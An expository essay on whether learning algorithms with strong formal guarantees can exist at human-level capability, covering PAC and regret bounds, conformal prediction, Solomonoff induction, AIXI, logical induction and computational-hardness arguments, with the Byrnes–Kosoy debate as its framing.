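# Can learning algorithms with strong formal guarantees exist at human-level capability, and what follows if they cannot?

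## What does the question mean, and where did it come from?

A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns data or experience into predictions or actions. Learning algorithms produce spam filters, image classifiers and large language models. A formal guarantee is a proved statement about how well the algorithm will do under stated assumptions, for example that it will misclassify at most one email in a hundred. Mathematicians and computer scientists have been proving such guarantees for decades, mostly for simple learners. Nobody has yet proved a comparable one for a learner with human-level capability, meaning one that learns and acts across open-ended domains about as well as a skilled person. Whether such a proof is possible matters to people who work on AI safety, because tests cover only the situations that the testers thought of, while a proof might also cover others.

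### Learning from examples

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the theory with an example about papayas. A newcomer to a Pacific island wants to predict which papayas are tasty. She notes each papaya's colour and softness, tastes it, and writes down the result. Her notes are the training data. Her method for turning notes into a rule is the learning algorithm, or learner for short. The resulting rule, say "orange and fairly soft means tasty", is the trained model. The same learner would have produced a different model from different fruit.

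The loss scores each prediction, in the simplest case 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The data distribution describes how often the market offers papayas with each combination of colour and softness. A rule's true error is its average loss over that distribution. The newcomer can't compute the true error because she doesn't know the distribution, but she can compute the training error, which is the rule's average loss on the fruit she has already tasted.

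The two can differ greatly. Suppose half the island's papayas are tasty, and take the rule that labels a papaya tasty only if it exactly matches one she has already eaten and liked. This rule makes no mistakes on her notes. But exact matches of colour and softness practically never recur, so the rule always labels new fruit "not tasty" and is wrong half the time. This failure is called overfitting. The usual remedy is for her to choose a limited set of candidate rules, called the hypothesis class, before tasting anything. She might allow only rules that label a papaya tasty when its colour and softness each fall within some range. Such a restriction is one form of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some hypotheses to others that fit the data equally well.

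Every learner needs some kind of bias. Bach (2022), in *Formal guarantees in machine learning, statistics, and optimization*, gives one of the "no free lunch" theorems behind this claim. For any learning algorithm and any rate of improvement, however slow, there is a data distribution on which the algorithm improves no faster than that rate. A guarantee therefore has to assume something about the world or measure the learner against a limited set of alternatives.

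### How many papayas does a proof need?

The most basic theorem of the field makes the first kind of move. It assumes that the hypothesis class H is finite and that one rule in H is always right, which theorists call the realizable case. It also assumes that the tasted papayas are independent draws from the same distribution as the papayas to come. The learner picks any rule in H that makes no mistakes on the m papayas in the notes. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, that rule's true error is at most ε, provided that

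m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where |H| is the number of rules in the class. This is a PAC bound, short for "probably approximately correct": δ is the allowance for an unlucky basket of fruit, and ε is the allowance for error.

In the proof, a rule is bad if its true error exceeds ε. A bad rule mislabels each new papaya with probability more than ε, so it labels all m papayas correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them labels all m correctly is at most |H|·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

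If the newcomer grades colour and softness from 1 to 10, there are 55 possible ranges for each, which gives 3,025 rules. With ε and δ both at 0.01, about 1,260 papayas are enough. If H instead contains 2^1000 rules, one for each string of 1,000 bits and far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, the requirement rises only to about 70,000. It grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, so each extra bit in a rule's description adds about 69 papayas. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David even suggest using the class of all C++ programs of up to a billion bits, which they regard as a fairly mild restriction.

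A large neural network with 10^12 parameters, each stored in 16 bits, takes 1.6 × 10^13 bits to write down, and the same formula gives a sample size of about 10^15 examples. With 10^13 examples, the formula guarantees only that the error is at most 111%. This bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but too loose to be useful. It is not evidence that the network will do badly or that it needs 10^15 examples. The formula uses nothing about papayas or how the learner searches, only the number of rules the learner could conceivably have ended up with, which is a very crude measure for a network.

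The assumption that some rule in H is perfect is also strong, since two papayas of the same colour and softness may well taste different. In the nonrealizable case, where no rule in H is perfect, a similar theorem holds, but it only limits how much worse the chosen rule is than the best rule in H, and the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

### Regret

Learners that act repeatedly in an environment that may change need a different measure of performance. The standard one is regret, which is how much more the learner has lost than the best policy in a fixed comparison class, chosen in hindsight. Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, motivate it with a client who buys a sophisticated algorithm and later complains that some simple policy of his own would have done better.

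Say the newcomer buys one papaya each morning for T days, from one of N stalls. Write ℓₜ(a) for the loss at stall a on day t, 1 for a bad fruit and 0 for a good one, and aₜ for the stall that she chose. Then

Regret(T) = Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a)

with the sums running over all T days and the minimum over all N stalls. By the criterion that Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, gives, an algorithm performs well if its worst-case regret grows more slowly than T, since its average daily shortfall against the best single stall then shrinks towards zero.

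A simple method achieves this. She starts by giving every stall a weight of 1, and each day she picks a stall at random with probability proportional to its weight. Each evening she learns which stalls sold bad papayas and multiplies their weights by a number slightly below 1. Blum and Mansour prove that, if this number is chosen suitably, her expected regret over T days with N stalls is at most 2√(T ln N). For ten stalls and one year, this bound is 58 more bad papayas than the best stall would have given her, or 0.16 a day. Over a hundred years, it falls to 0.016 a day.

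The proof assumes nothing about how the data are distributed. It holds even if the stallholders conspire against her, provided they fix each day's fruit before she makes that day's random pick. But low regret doesn't guarantee good fruit, since her regret is zero if every stall sells only bad fruit. The comparison class also has to be limited, because no algorithm can guarantee low regret against the best stall for each day, chosen in hindsight. Blum and Mansour show that for any algorithm, some sequence of losses over T days and N stalls forces a regret of at least T(1 − 1/N) against that standard, which for ten stalls is 328 bad papayas in a year.

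### Learner, model, output

The PAC bound and the regret bound are both guarantees for a learner. They hold before any data arrive, for whatever model the learner then produces from the data.

A guarantee can instead apply to one trained model, a distinction that Bach also draws. Suppose the newcomer has settled on a rule and tries it on 10,000 fresh papayas. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, she can be 99% confident that the rule's true error is at most about two percentage points above the error she measured. This holds however she found the rule and however large it is, so the same test works for a network with a trillion parameters. But the guarantee covers only the model she tested, so she has to test again if she retrains.

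A guarantee can also cover a single output. Someone choosing a papaya can cut it open and taste it. Mathematics has a better version of this in the proof checker, a small trusted program, such as the kernel of the proof language Lean, that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Once the checker accepts a proof, readers don't need to trust whoever or whatever wrote it, but the next proof from the same source needs its own check.

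The question about learning algorithms is the most ambitious of these, because a strong enough theorem about the learner would cover every model it produces and those models' outputs.

### What makes a guarantee strong

A guarantee is strong if it is informative, applies to an efficient algorithm, and covers situations in which the learner was not tested. If any of these conditions is dropped, the question has a trivial answer.

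The 111% bound is enough if the guarantee need not be informative, and the newcomer's weighting method is enough if the algorithm need not be efficient. If she applies her method to all 2^1000 rules instead of the ten stalls, her regret after a million predictions is at most about 53,000, or 5% per prediction, for any sequence of papayas. This guarantee is informative, and it covers fruit that nobody has ever tested. But after every prediction she would have to update 2^1000 weights, a number with 302 digits, and no physical computer could do that even once.

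The remaining condition concerns where the guarantee applies. The test on 10,000 papayas is easy to run and informative, but it is worth little on the next island, where the fruit may be of another variety. A papaya from another island counts as a new situation here, while another from the same market does not. Theorists speak of distribution shift when a learner meets situations that differ from those in which it was trained or tested. Most PAC bounds assume that no shift takes place. Bach describes the assumptions needed to judge performance from training data alone as strong and often unverifiable. These assumptions are especially doubtful for a system of human-level capability, because people want such a system for work that nobody has done before.

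Computer scientists have long wanted something close to a strong guarantee. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), the paper that founded PAC learning, starts by observing that humans learn new concepts without being programmed. Valiant wanted machines that provably learn whole classes of concepts in a feasible number of steps, with classes rich enough for general-purpose knowledge. The paper showed how to do this for a few kinds of logical expression. It also noted, based on cryptography, that some functions that are easy to compute are probably impossible to learn efficiently. Valiant's definition doesn't cover distribution shift, because it assumes the learner is tested on the same distribution its examples came from, whatever that distribution is.

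### The exchange between Byrnes and Kosoy

The question's present wording goes back to a 2021 discussion between two AI safety researchers, Steven Byrnes and Vanessa Kosoy, in the comments on Byrnes's post "Research agenda update". Kosoy originated the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme that aims at a mathematical theory of agents, including humans, based on learning theory. She proposed splitting the safety problem into two tasks. The first is to state a mathematical condition such that any AI meeting it is both safe and capable. The second is to find an efficient algorithm that meets the condition. She assigned this second task to the general effort to develop "learning algorithms with strong formal guarantees".

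Byrnes put a lot of weight on the possibility that such algorithms do not exist, at least not at human-level capability. The phrase made him think of regret bounds for bandit algorithms. These are learners like the papaya buyer, except that they find out only about the stall they bought from. He had trouble imagining how such a bound could apply to a learner that has to discover new concepts, when nobody knows beforehand what the concepts look like, how many there are or how hard they will be to find.

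Kosoy disagreed. She argued that human brains show that such algorithms exist, and cited deep learning as further evidence. Since no algorithm can learn everything, these learners must be good at some particular space of hypotheses. They are so general that she suspected this space has a simple mathematical description, from which performance bounds could follow. She also replied to the concern about concepts that nobody can foresee, saying that one can prove a theorem about every x without being able to imagine every x.

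Kosoy and Byrnes agreed that nobody has a performance guarantee for the brain, or for AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Kosoy argued that lacking a theorem is normal for research that has not yet succeeded. Byrnes expected that any successful proof would need to show, as its "Lemma 1", that the learner is aligned, meaning that its goals match the objective its designers set. A "no" to the question could also mean more than one thing, because an algorithm might perform superbly even if nobody can prove that it does.

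Much of the disagreement is about whether the hypothesis space that Kosoy has in mind can be written down. In a later interview with Will Petillo, she conceded that this is far off. She considers the theory basically solved for support vector machines, an older method of fitting models to data. For deep learning, there are results for networks of two or three layers and under other simplifying assumptions, but no mathematical description of the class of hypotheses that full-sized networks learn.

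### From a hypothetical learner to existing ones

The human-level learner in this dispute was hypothetical in 2021, but as of late 2026 AI systems work at or above expert level in several fields and remain unreliable in others. On 26 October OpenAI published results that its models had obtained on the Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem about how little room it takes to turn a needle, and on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. Nine days later it described an autonomous pipeline that had found, validated and written patches for 948 security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) documents more mixed results in the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October completed without help an estimated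 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Some of the rise may come from researchers giving the agents different tasks. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call a model "jagged" when it performs like an expert on many hard tasks and fails at others that most people find simple. The question is therefore now largely about systems that exist, and a jagged system's success on one kind of task is poor evidence that it will succeed on another.

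## Which guarantees already hold, whatever the learner's capability?

Some statements about a jagged system are easy to prove, even though the system is hard to trust. One family of theorems uses only the system's outputs and the right answers, so it applies equally to a coin flip, a language model and a learner with human-level capability. Another family concerns idealised learners with unlimited computing power. Nobody in the dispute doubts either family, but Byrnes and Kosoy disagree about how much more anyone can prove.

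### A test on fresh cases

Suppose a hospital buys a program that labels scans "healthy" or "diseased", without knowing how it works. The staff pick 10,000 scans at random from the hospital's usual flow, make sure the developers have never seen them, and determine the correct label for each. The program gets 5% of them wrong. Its true error rate might be higher, because the sample may happen to be an easy one.

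Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the papaya buyer her margin of two percentage points, limits how much higher. For n independent cases, each scored 0 or 1,

P(true error ≥ measured error + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, the staff set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln 20 / 2n) = √(2.996 / 20,000) ≈ 0.012

So they can be 95% confident that the true error is below about 6.2%. As with the papayas, this bound doesn't depend on the program's size or how it was trained. Bounds computed from the training data alone are much harder to get.

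The calculation requires the staff to choose the program before they see its results. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) compares learning to choosing an archer for a competition after letting each candidate shoot once. With enough poor archers, one will probably hit the bullseye by luck. If the hospital tries 1,000 programs on the same scans and keeps the best, it must allow for 1,000 chances of a lucky result, but the margin rises only to √(ln 20,000 / 20,000), or 2.2 percentage points.

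### Following the better of two predictors

The hospital may instead own two programs and not know which will do better next year. The method that the papaya buyer used on her stalls works here too, and its best-known form is the Hedge algorithm of Freund and Schapire. For each scan, Hedge picks one of K programs at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ηL), where L is the number of errors that the program has made so far and η is a small positive number. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives the bound for T scans with η = √(8 ln K / T):

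expected errors of Hedge − errors of the best program ≤ √((T/2) ln K)

With two programs and a million scans, the right-hand side is 589, so Hedge makes fewer than six more errors per 10,000 scans than whichever program turns out to be better.

The proof tracks W, the sum of e^(−ηL) over all K programs. W starts at K and ends at no less than e^(−ηL\*), where L\* is the best program's error count, because the sum includes that program's term. By Hoeffding's lemma, each round multiplies W by at most e^(−ηq + η²/8), where q is the probability that Hedge errs in that round. Over T rounds, this implies e^(−ηL\*) ≤ K·e^(−ηH + η²T/8), where H is Hedge's expected number of errors. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives H − L\* ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8, and the chosen η minimizes the right-hand side.

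Like the papaya buyer's bound, this bound doesn't require the data to come from a fixed distribution, and according to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), no algorithm can improve on the bound's rate of growth. The hospital could combine a program that is often excellent but unreliable with one that is mediocre but consistent, and it would provably do almost as well as if it had known in advance which to follow.

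### Sets of answers

Conformal prediction, the remaining black-box method, gives a list of answers instead of a single one. Say the hospital has a program that assigns a probability to each of 50 diagnoses. The staff take 999 past cases whose diagnoses they know, and score each case by one minus the probability that the program gave to the correct diagnosis. They use the 900th smallest score as a threshold. For a new patient, they list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold. The list contains the correct diagnosis with probability at least 90%.

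The proof assumes that the 999 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order leaves their joint probability unchanged. The new case is then equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it has at least a 900 in 1,000 chance of being among the lowest 900. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the general theorem that, if the data are exchangeable, conformal prediction produces a set that contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α, for any α the user picks.

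A bad program gets the same coverage as a good one, but its lists are longer. If there are too few old cases, the list contains every possible answer. Under the condition in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a user who wants 99% coverage needs at least 99 old cases before the method can rule out any answer.

### What the black-box guarantees leave out

Now suppose the hospital installs a new scanner. This is a distribution shift, so the test result no longer applies. Neither does the conformal guarantee, because the next scan is no longer exchangeable with the 999 old ones. Hedge's guarantee still holds, but it means only that Hedge will do nearly as well as the better of two programs, and both may fail on the new images.

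Conformal prediction doesn't set an absolute standard of performance either, since a program that has learned nothing still reaches 90% coverage by listing 45 of the 50 diagnoses. The test on fresh scans does measure performance in absolute terms, but only once the program exists, and nothing guarantees that the result will be good.

All three guarantees also concern averages or totals, which a single disastrous error barely changes. Hedge's 589 extra errors could all be missed tumours. A program that makes no mistakes on 10,000 test scans could still, at 95% confidence, misread about 300 of the next million, and the test doesn't show which ones. Conformal coverage is an average over patients and over the choice of old cases, so a 90% guarantee can hold even if the lists are always right for common diseases and always wrong for a rare one. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) describes guaranteeing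 90% coverage for each kind of patient separately as unachievable without degenerate prediction sets, which are useless because they leave almost nothing out.

Finally, these methods all require someone to know the right answers. The test and the conformal method need them for a past sample, and Hedge needs them after every round to score every program. If the hospital learns only how the program it followed did, a variant called Exp3 still works, but *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) gives a bound for it that grows with √(TN log N) for N programs, about √N times worse than Hedge's. None of these methods gives any bound for work that nobody can grade, such as a plan whose results will appear in twenty years. Hedge's bound also takes the sequence of cases as given, so it doesn't count the harm if a wrong answer today makes tomorrow's cases worse or leads into a trap, a state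 that the learner can never leave.

### Solomonoff induction

With unlimited computing power, a learner can have a guarantee that covers almost any kind of shift. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a learner in 1964. It predicts a sequence of bits one at a time, and its hypothesis class contains every computer program.

Setting it up requires choosing a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. In effect, this is a choice of programming language. Every program of length l bits gets a weight of 2^(−l), so each extra bit halves the weight. With a suitable coding, the weights add up to at most 1. After each new bit of data, the learner discards every program whose output doesn't match the data so far. It then predicts the next bit by comparing the total weight of the remaining programs that print a 1 next with the total weight of those that print a 0. *A Philosophical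 Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents this as a union of Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the data and Ockham's preference for simple ones.

Suppose the data so far are 010101. A 10-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 20-bit program prints 01 fifty times and then only zeros. (Real programs would be longer, but only the difference in length affects their relative weight.) Both programs fit the data, but the shorter one has 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight, so between these two the learner assigns odds of 1,024 to 1 that the pattern will continue past the hundredth bit. If it doesn't, the shorter program's weight falls to zero at the first bit that breaks the pattern.

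The guarantee has a short proof when a program generates the sequence without randomness. The learner always predicts the bit with more weight behind it. Each error eliminates the programs that predicted the wrong bit, which held at least half of the remaining weight, so after k errors at most 2^(−k) is left. The program that generates the sequence is never eliminated, and its weight is 2^(−K), where K is its length in bits, so k can't exceed K. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the learner makes at most 1,000 errors, however long the sequence runs.

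When the data are random, the learner cannot hope to predict every bit, and the theorem instead compares its probabilities with the true ones. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives Solomonoff's result in this form:

expected sum over all time of (predicted probability − true probability)² < ½ · ln 2 · K(μ)

Here μ is the true distribution, which must be computable, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes it. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the infinite sum is less than about 347, plus a small constant. The data need not be independent, and the future need not look like the past. The bound still holds when a new scanner is introduced, as long as some program describes the entire sequence, including the scanner's arrival.

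This is very nearly a strong guarantee, but it limits the number of errors without limiting when they occur. A program that prints 01 a billion times and then changes its pattern is only slightly longer than one that never changes, so the learner can make two billion correct predictions and then be wrong when the pattern changes. And if the shortest description of the world is a billion bits long, the theorem permits about a billion errors.

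The decisive problem is that no computer can carry out the procedure. It would have to determine which of infinitely many programs will ever print another bit, and some of them run forever without printing anything. The *Treatise* explains that a computer can approach the required sum from below by running more programs for longer, but nobody can tell at any stage how close it has come. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training a huge model to predict internet text can be viewed as a resource-bounded approximation of this ideal. If so, the proof does not apply to the approximation, because it depends on the true program keeping its weight, and a practical learner may have no counterpart of that program among its hypotheses.

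### From prediction to action

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea to an agent called AIXI. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. AIXI weights every computable environment by 2^(−K), where K is the length of the environment's shortest program, and updates the weights as observations come in. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward, averaged over these environments. A discount rate sets how much weight later rewards get.

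By construction, no other agent achieves a higher average reward under this weighting. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every individual environment. Kosoy objects to this limitation in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme. She argues that we observe only one universe, and that doing well on average across many possible universes doesn't ensure doing well in ours. She wants guarantees that hold for each environment in a class.

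The average also depends on the choice of universal machine, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. This hardly matters for prediction, because switching machines changes the number of errors Solomonoff's predictor makes only by a constant (*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that no similar result holds for AIXI.

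For any computable policy, however poor, Leike and Hutter's main construction gives a universal machine on which AIXI keeps following that policy. Suppose the papaya buyer's policy is "always buy from stall 3". Leike and Hutter define an environment that behaves normally while she follows the policy but gives her zero reward forever, which they call hell, once she buys anywhere else. They then choose the machine so that this environment has, say, 100 times as much weight as all the normal possibilities together. Buying from stall 3 never corrects the imbalance, because the hell hypothesis and the normal one make identical predictions about stall 3. Only buying elsewhere could tell them apart, but AIXI calculates that this is worth less than 1% of the maximum reward. So AIXI stays at stall 3 as long as it expects more than 1% there, even if the next stall is perfect.

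The required distortion is small. Leike and Hutter estimate that the bad machine needs about seven extra bits of instructions to run any program written for the ordinary one. Seven bits add at most seven to the limit on Solomonoff's errors, yet they can ruin AIXI completely, because an agent sees only the consequences of what it did, while a predictor sees the right answer whatever it predicted. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as exploring automatically whenever exploration is likely to be worthwhile. That is true by AIXI's own weights, but those weights may imply that exploration is never worthwhile.

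Leike and Hutter also examined the other senses in which AIXI was supposed to be optimal, including Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. They proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this property doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy. They concluded that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain".

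Choosing a natural machine instead of such a perverse one would make AIXI's misbehaviour less likely, but nobody has managed to define "natural". Leike and Hutter agree that their machines should count as unnatural. The *Treatise* proposes that a machine is natural if a short program can simulate it on some agreed reference machine, but concedes that there is no agreement on the reference. The choice therefore rests on judgement rather than a theorem. A better remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own calculations recommend. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), this can alleviate AIXI's failure to converge to the best actions. But exploration is dangerous when mistakes are irreversible. Leike and Hutter note that one such agent has to take actions which it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

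AIXI is also incomputable. Its hypothesis class contains only computable environments, so it leaves out any world that contains a second AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours a variant called reflective AIXI, which can reason about agents like itself and which a computer can approximate better and better over time. However, this variant still assumes unlimited computation.

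### Logical induction

Unlike Solomonoff's learner, real reasoners are uncertain about what a known program will print when they lack the time to run it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) constructs an algorithm for handling this uncertainty. The algorithm can run on an actual computer, which the two ideals above cannot.

The algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements while a slow theorem prover works through them. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. Their criterion of good reasoning is that no trader whose strategy is computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited sum. For example, if the algorithm kept pricing statements of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, a trader could make unlimited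 profits by selling those shares. So the price has to settle near 10 cents for large n, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits.

To meet the criterion, the algorithm each day combines a growing list of traders into one big trader, giving each a budget and less money to those further down the list. It then searches through all possible price lists until it finds one at which the big trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whichever statements turn out to be true. The big trader's gains over all days therefore add up to less than a dollar. If any single trader could make unlimited profits, the big trader could too, so no trader can.

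Many good properties follow from this, among them that the probabilities converge and become logically consistent in the limit. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm satisfying their criterion, no computable formula can give how long one must wait until a provable statement has a probability above, say, 99%. Such a formula would let one determine whether any given statement is provable, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can do that. The search through price lists is also far too slow to be practical, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Logical induction covers far richer patterns than Hedge but guarantees far less about any particular day, whereas Hedge's bound applies after any stated number of rounds.

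### Doesn't "no free lunch" forbid all this?

Learners that succeed in every computable world may seem to contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, which people often cite as proof that general learning is impossible. Bach's version, about rates of improvement, concerns the worst case for each learner, while David Wolpert's original version concerns an average. If every possible way of labelling a finite set of cases with 0s and 1s gets equal weight, then every learner has an average error of exactly one half on the cases it hasn't seen.

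The proof works by counting. Suppose there are 20 scans and the learner has seen the labels of 10. The other 10 can be labelled in 1,024 ways, all of which fit the training data equally well. Whatever the learner guesses for an unseen scan, it's right in 512 of these labellings and wrong in the other 512. Averaged over all 1,024, a superb radiologist therefore does no better than a coin flip. So for every learner, there is some labelling on which it does no better than a coin flip on the unseen scans.

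The theorem depends on the equal weights, which amount to assuming that the past carries no information about the future. Nearly all labellings are patternless. Of all the ways to label a million scans, fewer than one in 2^1000 has a description even 1,000 bits shorter than a plain list of the labels. So the theorem rules out a learner that is good on all problems alike, nearly all of which are noise, but not one that is good on the problems that occur in practice. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert expresses performance as an inner product, a measure of how well two lists of numbers line up. One list describes the learner and the other gives the probability of each target function, so a learner does well when its bias matches the functions that are likely to occur.

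Solomonoff's learner has such a bias, since it favours worlds with short programs and gives no weight to incomputable ones. The other guarantees assume nothing about which labelling is true, but they are weaker. Hedge, for example, is compared only with the programs it was given. Sterkenburg and Grünwald generalise this observation in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022). They argue that many standard algorithms take a hypothesis class as an input and can be proved to do as well as possible relative to whatever class the user supplies. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) states the limit of this defence, which is that no particular class has an absolute justification. Kosoy's position is consistent with that limit, since her argument concerns only one particular class of hypotheses.

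### Universal search

In one sense, computer scientists already have the best possible algorithm for any problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a number. Leonid Levin described it in 1973. It runs all programs side by side, gives each l-bit program a share 2^(−l) of the computing time, and checks whatever they print until a correct solution appears. If some l-bit program finds a solution in time t, including the check, Levin's method finds one in time at most 2^l · t. The factor 2^l doesn't depend on the number to be factored, so as the numbers get larger, the running time of Levin's method grows no faster than that of the best program, even if nobody ever discovers that program.

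Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduced the factor to 5. His algorithm starts from a formal specification of the task and divides its time among three activities. It spends 10% on listing all possible proofs, looking for any that show that some program meets the specification within some time limit. Another 10% goes into working out those limits for the input at hand, and the remaining 80% into running the program with the lowest limit so far. For any program p that provably meets the specification within a provable time tₚ, the total is at most

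5·tₚ + dₚ·(time needed to compute tₚ) + cₚ

where dₚ and cₚ don't depend on the input. Hutter's example is the multiplication of large tables of numbers, for which nobody knows the fastest method. If a faster one exists and has a proof, his algorithm already matches it to within a factor of 5 on large enough tables.

The same reasoning applies to learning. If an efficient learner exists that provably meets a strong guarantee, and the guarantee can be stated formally, then universal search will find a learner that is about as fast. In that sense the algorithm has been available since 2002, and only its constants make it impractical. Levin's method may take 40 trillion years to find a 100-bit program (about a dozen characters of text) that runs in one nanosecond. Hutter's constant cₚ contains the factor 2^L, where L is the length of the proof in bits, so a proof of only 125 characters requires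 more than 10^300 steps before the factor of 5 matters. Hutter presents the result partly as a warning against ignoring constants.

His theorem also doesn't help with poorly specified problems, as he says, and nobody has written a formal specification of "acts about as well as a skilled person". For agents that simply maximise a given reward, Hutter had earlier found a computable relative of AIXI that is superior to any agent limited to time t and memory l, but it takes time of the order of t · 2^l. For the trillion-parameter network considered earlier, which takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, 2^l has almost five trillion digits.

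## Does computational complexity rule out an efficient learner with guarantees?

Universal search finds an efficient learner with a strong guarantee only if one exists. If none does, the proof will most likely come from complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires. In this field, an algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. Under widely held assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every rule that a small program can compute. But people can't learn every such rule either, so this limit doesn't rule out an efficient learner with a strong guarantee and human-level capability.

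### Enough data, too little time

About 70,000 papayas were enough for the buyer to choose safely among 2^1000 rules, but the PAC theorem doesn't provide a way to find a rule that fits her notes, and trying them one at a time could take 2^1000 attempts. For some classes there is a faster method. If every rule consists of a range of colours and a range of softness, she can find one that fits in a single pass through her notes, by taking the lowest and highest values of each among the tasty fruit. For other classes, nobody knows a fast method. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) therefore distinguishes between whether a class of models can express the right rule, whether a finite sample is enough to identify it, and whether a computer can find it in a feasible time.

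Finding the rule can be hard even for a tiny neural network. Blum and Rivest studied a network with two hidden units and one output unit, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold. They proved that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP is also quick to solve, no efficient algorithm can always find fitting weights when they exist.

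As Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar point out, this is a worst-case result. Any given efficient algorithm fails on some sets of examples, but the sets that occur in practice may be easy. The result also applies only to a learner that must produce a network of exactly this shape. Pitt and Valiant showed in 1988 that a hard learning problem can become easy when the learner may express its answer in another form. Suppose a papaya is tasty if it meets all the conditions on at least one of three lists. Finding three such lists that fit the data is NP-hard. But every such rule can be rewritten as one long list of requirements of the form "A or B or C", and that list is easy to learn. The learner starts with all possible requirements of this form and crosses out each one that some tasty papaya violates.

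### Learning as codebreaking

Cryptography provides an argument that applies whatever form the learner's model takes. It uses pseudorandom functions, which come in families with one function for each secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function from a table filled in by coin flips, even if it can obtain the function's output on any inputs it selects. The standard cipher AES is believed to behave this way. With a 128-bit key, it turns each 128-bit input into a scrambled output, whose first bit can serve as a yes-or-no label.

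Suppose an efficient algorithm could learn every function computed by a small circuit, which is a network of simple logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A codebreaker could then use it to test whether an unknown function is pseudorandom or a table of coin flips. She trains the learner on labels for random inputs and tests the resulting model on fresh inputs. If the function is pseudorandom, a small circuit computes it, so the learner's guarantee applies and the model is right, say, 99% of the time. If the function is a table of coin flips, the fresh labels are independent of the earlier ones, so the model is right about half the time. The codebreaker can therefore tell the two cases apart, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function. So if pseudorandom functions exist, no such learner can exist.

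The argument still works if the learner guarantees only 51% accuracy instead of 99%, or if it can choose its own inputs. The obstacle is computing time, not a shortage of data. There are 2^128 possible keys, so by the PAC formula about 9,300 examples are enough for an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence. But a computer testing a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

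Valiant's 1984 remark about unlearnable functions rested on this argument and on a construction by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali. Later work showed that pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a likely example, since nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product.

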